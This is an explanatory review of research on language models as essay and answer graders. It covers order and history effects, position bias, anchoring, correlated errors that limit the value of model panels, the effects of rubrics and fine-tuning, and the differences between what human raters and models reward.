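A model grader has no memory of earlier essays unless they are in the same conversation. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this history affects grades, using 50 reading reports from a graduate software engineering course. Grok 4.1 Fast graded the reports under three conditions: each report in its own conversation, all of them in one conversation in alphabetical order, and all of them in one conversation in reverse order. The grades for each condition were averaged over three runs.

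Grades in both conversations differed significantly from the separate grades. The two orders did not differ significantly in overall level, but they ranked the students differently, with an intraclass correlation of 0.53. Agreement with the separate grades was 0.37 for alphabetical order and 0.51 for reverse order. When Grok graded all 180 of the course's reports separately, any two runs correlated at 0.67 or higher, which implies a correlation of about 0.86 between averages of three runs. Ordinary noise probably explains only part of the disagreement. However, noise can also accumulate within a conversation, because an unusual early grade stays in the history for every later report. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of order.

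Zhou and colleagues also conclude that separate grading matches human judgment better, but this is based on only 12 reports with low human grades. Separate grading put five of them (42%) in its bottom fifth, compared with four (33%) and three (25%) for the two conversations.

Putting several texts in one request can also affect their scores. In *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (2025), models scored how relevant passages were to a search query, one by one or all together. GPT-4o gave similar scores both ways. Claude Sonnet and Amazon's Nova Pro gave much lower scores when they scored the passages together, except to those at the very front. When the researchers split the list into smaller batches, scores could jump at the start of each one. Shuffling the passages worked better than keeping the original order.

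Position bias is the same problem when comparing only two texts. In *LCES* (2025), reversing the order of two TOEFL essays changed the verdict of Mistral 7B, a small model, on 51% of pairs, about as often as if it had chosen at random. Larger models such as GPT-4o were more consistent.

### Psychological explanations

Language models learn from human writing, including reviews, marked work and arguments about quality. They could have picked up human habits of judgment from it, so human psychology is a reasonable source of hypotheses about them. But similar behaviour can have different causes in people and models. For example, tiredness can't explain why a model's scores drop in the middle of a batch that it receives all at once.

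Anchoring is a useful test because its usual explanation predicts that seeing a lower number first should lead to a lower answer. The usual explanation is that people start from the number they have seen and don't move far enough away from it. In a classic experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The estimates were 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65.

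In the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, GPT-4.1's rating of a summary followed this prediction, but its rating of a creative text did not depend on the size of the earlier score. A note that called the creative text a revision but gave no score lowered its average rating from 5.00 to 4.80, and adding a failing score lowered it to 4.36. These drops look more like a reaction to learning that the text had needed more work than an effect of the earlier score's size.

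The cause of a rating error matters when choosing a remedy, since a break may help a tired teacher but does nothing for a model. When earlier scores influence later ones, the most direct remedy is to leave the earlier scores out of the request, which works whatever the cause.

### Why averaging models may not help

Exam boards often have two people mark an essay, because errors that differ between raters partly cancel out in the average. Suppose each of *n* graders makes errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two graders correlate at $\rho$. The variance of the error in their average is

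$$\text{Var}(\bar{e}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)\rho\right]$$

If the errors are uncorrelated, this is $\sigma^2/n$, which approaches zero as the panel grows. If $\rho$ is positive, it never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$.

In the earlier example of dividing up a score, the invented batch of essays had an error variance of 0.5, of which 0.2 came from irrelevant influences that all graders share. Two graders' errors therefore correlate at 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The table shows the typical error of the average, in points.

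| Correlation of errors | 1 grader | 3 graders | 9 graders | Unlimited graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

At a correlation of 0.4, nine graders reduce the error only as much as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.4) = 2.1 independent graders would.

Real models are close to this example. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The pairs came from three collections with 100 human labels per pair, and the majority label counted as correct. The models' errors correlated at 0.33 to 0.39 on average, which makes the nine models worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes. *RoPoLL* (2026), a study of how to combine model graders, gives a typical correlation of 0.3 to 0.7 between graders.

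On Kohli's main collection, the majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. On the other two collections, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Models from different companies were also correlated. The most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, and a panel with one model per company was worth only 1.9 votes. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

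Kohli estimates that human panels are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, but this comparison favours people. Kohli counts the human majority as correct, so a mistake that most people share doesn't count as an error. Kohli also draws labels at random from all the answers to each item, which removes any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes across items. Human errors can be correlated too, for example when raters had the same training.

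Asking one model several times helps even less if it tends to repeat its errors. Yang and colleagues took majority votes over repeated runs at temperature 0.7. On LLMBar, errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 across runs of the Qwen3 models and at 0.66 to 0.71 across runs of the MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

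This model is a poor illustration of correlated errors preventing a gain, because it was right less than half of the time, and five independent votes of that quality would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%. The results across all the single-model panels are more convincing. Predictions that assumed independent errors differed from the panels' actual accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM. Allowing for correlation reduced these differences to 0.8 and 0.4 points, though the researchers estimated the correlations from the same votes.

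Other tests of panels have had similar results. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models on whether answers were correct, the best of ten three-model panels reached 89.61%, only 0.06 points above the best single model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found no panel that clearly beat the best single grader on any of seven sets of graded answers. It also found that on 82 of 83 confident errors by a decision model called Jev, the median of three language models was the same wrong answer. Some of the human labels used to identify these errors may be mistaken, but a user who took the models' agreement as confirmation would have had no warning of the errors.

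A panel of models can still agree with human raters better than a typical single model does. Jiao and colleagues averaged the overall scores that ten models gave to stories and emails by learners of Chinese. The mean quadratically weighted kappa with two human raters across four tasks was 0.63 for the averaged scores, compared with 0.51 for the ten models individually and 0.70 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone. A panel is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which model is best. If there are enough human-scored texts to identify the best model, using it alone may be cheaper and more accurate.

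### Training raters and instructing models

Exam boards control rater effects with standard rubrics, training on scored examples, and checks during and after marking. Users of models can put the rubric and examples in the prompt, or train the model further on marked work (fine-tuning).

Kim and colleagues prepared their chatbot in a way that resembled human rater training. In a pilot, the chatbot did not use the full range of scores and ignored the word limit. They then added more scored essays and an instruction about length, and its performance improved.

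Rubrics and graded examples seem to affect models' grading differently. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025) tested six models on answers from a bioinformatics course. The models graded more strictly with only a rubric, and did best with both a rubric and graded examples. When Kucia and colleagues asked models for separate marks on several traits, rubrics made of short keyword lists generally worked better than long guidelines.

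The source of an example's score also matters. Human raters train on essays with trusted scores. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), the model grader itself scores a reference answer, and later requests include that score. This might make the grader more consistent, but it can't correct a standard that is too strict.

Models can also take an instruction much more literally than its author intended, whereas a human marker might ask whether the examiner meant it. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, added a short "strict grader" passage to the instructions for two computer science exams. The passage raised the average error of 14 of 17 downloadable models to at least 8 points, and three stopped grading altogether. Two sentences about withholding credit caused these problems. One of them, "never give partial credit",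 was enough on its own to make two of three models stop grading.

Fine-tuning largely fixed this. After light training on about 3,900 graded answers from the two exams, five small models agreed with a pair of human graders at least as well as a human grader did, and harsh instructions changed their average error by at most 0.32 points. The result covers only those exams. Training a model to match particular graders can teach it their irrelevant preferences, and training human raters can likewise make them agree on the wrong thing.

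### What people and models reward

People and models can agree closely on scores while rewarding different qualities. *Divergent Preferences Between Human Raters and Large Language Models*, a paper at AERA's 2026 meeting, related scores from human raters and the language model Qwen to 16 features of 505 English essays by Chinese high school students. The overall scores were highly consistent, but Qwen gave more weight to accurate grammar, sophisticated vocabulary and complex sentences, especially in high-scoring essays. The human raters tolerated minor errors and gave more weight to content and visual presentation. In Qwen's scores, complex vocabulary could make up for mistakes in grammar and spelling.

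If that pattern is general, a student could get a higher mark from a model by using harder words without improving the ideas. Other studies partly support the pattern. Kucia and colleagues found that models marked grammar and conventions more harshly than people did, and the model in the Rasch study *Judging the Judges* was also strict on language conventions.

Kim and colleagues found much closer agreement between human raters and a chatbot on the essay features that correlated with their scores. The number of words in an essay correlated at 0.62 with both human raters' marks for content and at 0.61 with the chatbot's. The number of modifiers per noun phrase correlated with marks for language use at 0.35 and 0.32 for the two people and 0.37 for the chatbot. But the researchers examined only features that correlated above 0.30 with the raters' scores, so they could have missed features that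 mattered to only the people or only the chatbot. Correlations also don't show how much weight a grader gives to a feature, because longer essays may be better in other ways.

The instructions may explain some of the difference between the studies. Kim and colleagues told their chatbot not to deduct marks for minor grammatical errors if the essay was comprehensible. Even so, its average mark for language use was 2.08, compared with 2.46 and 2.13 from the two human raters. Its average mark for content was higher than theirs.
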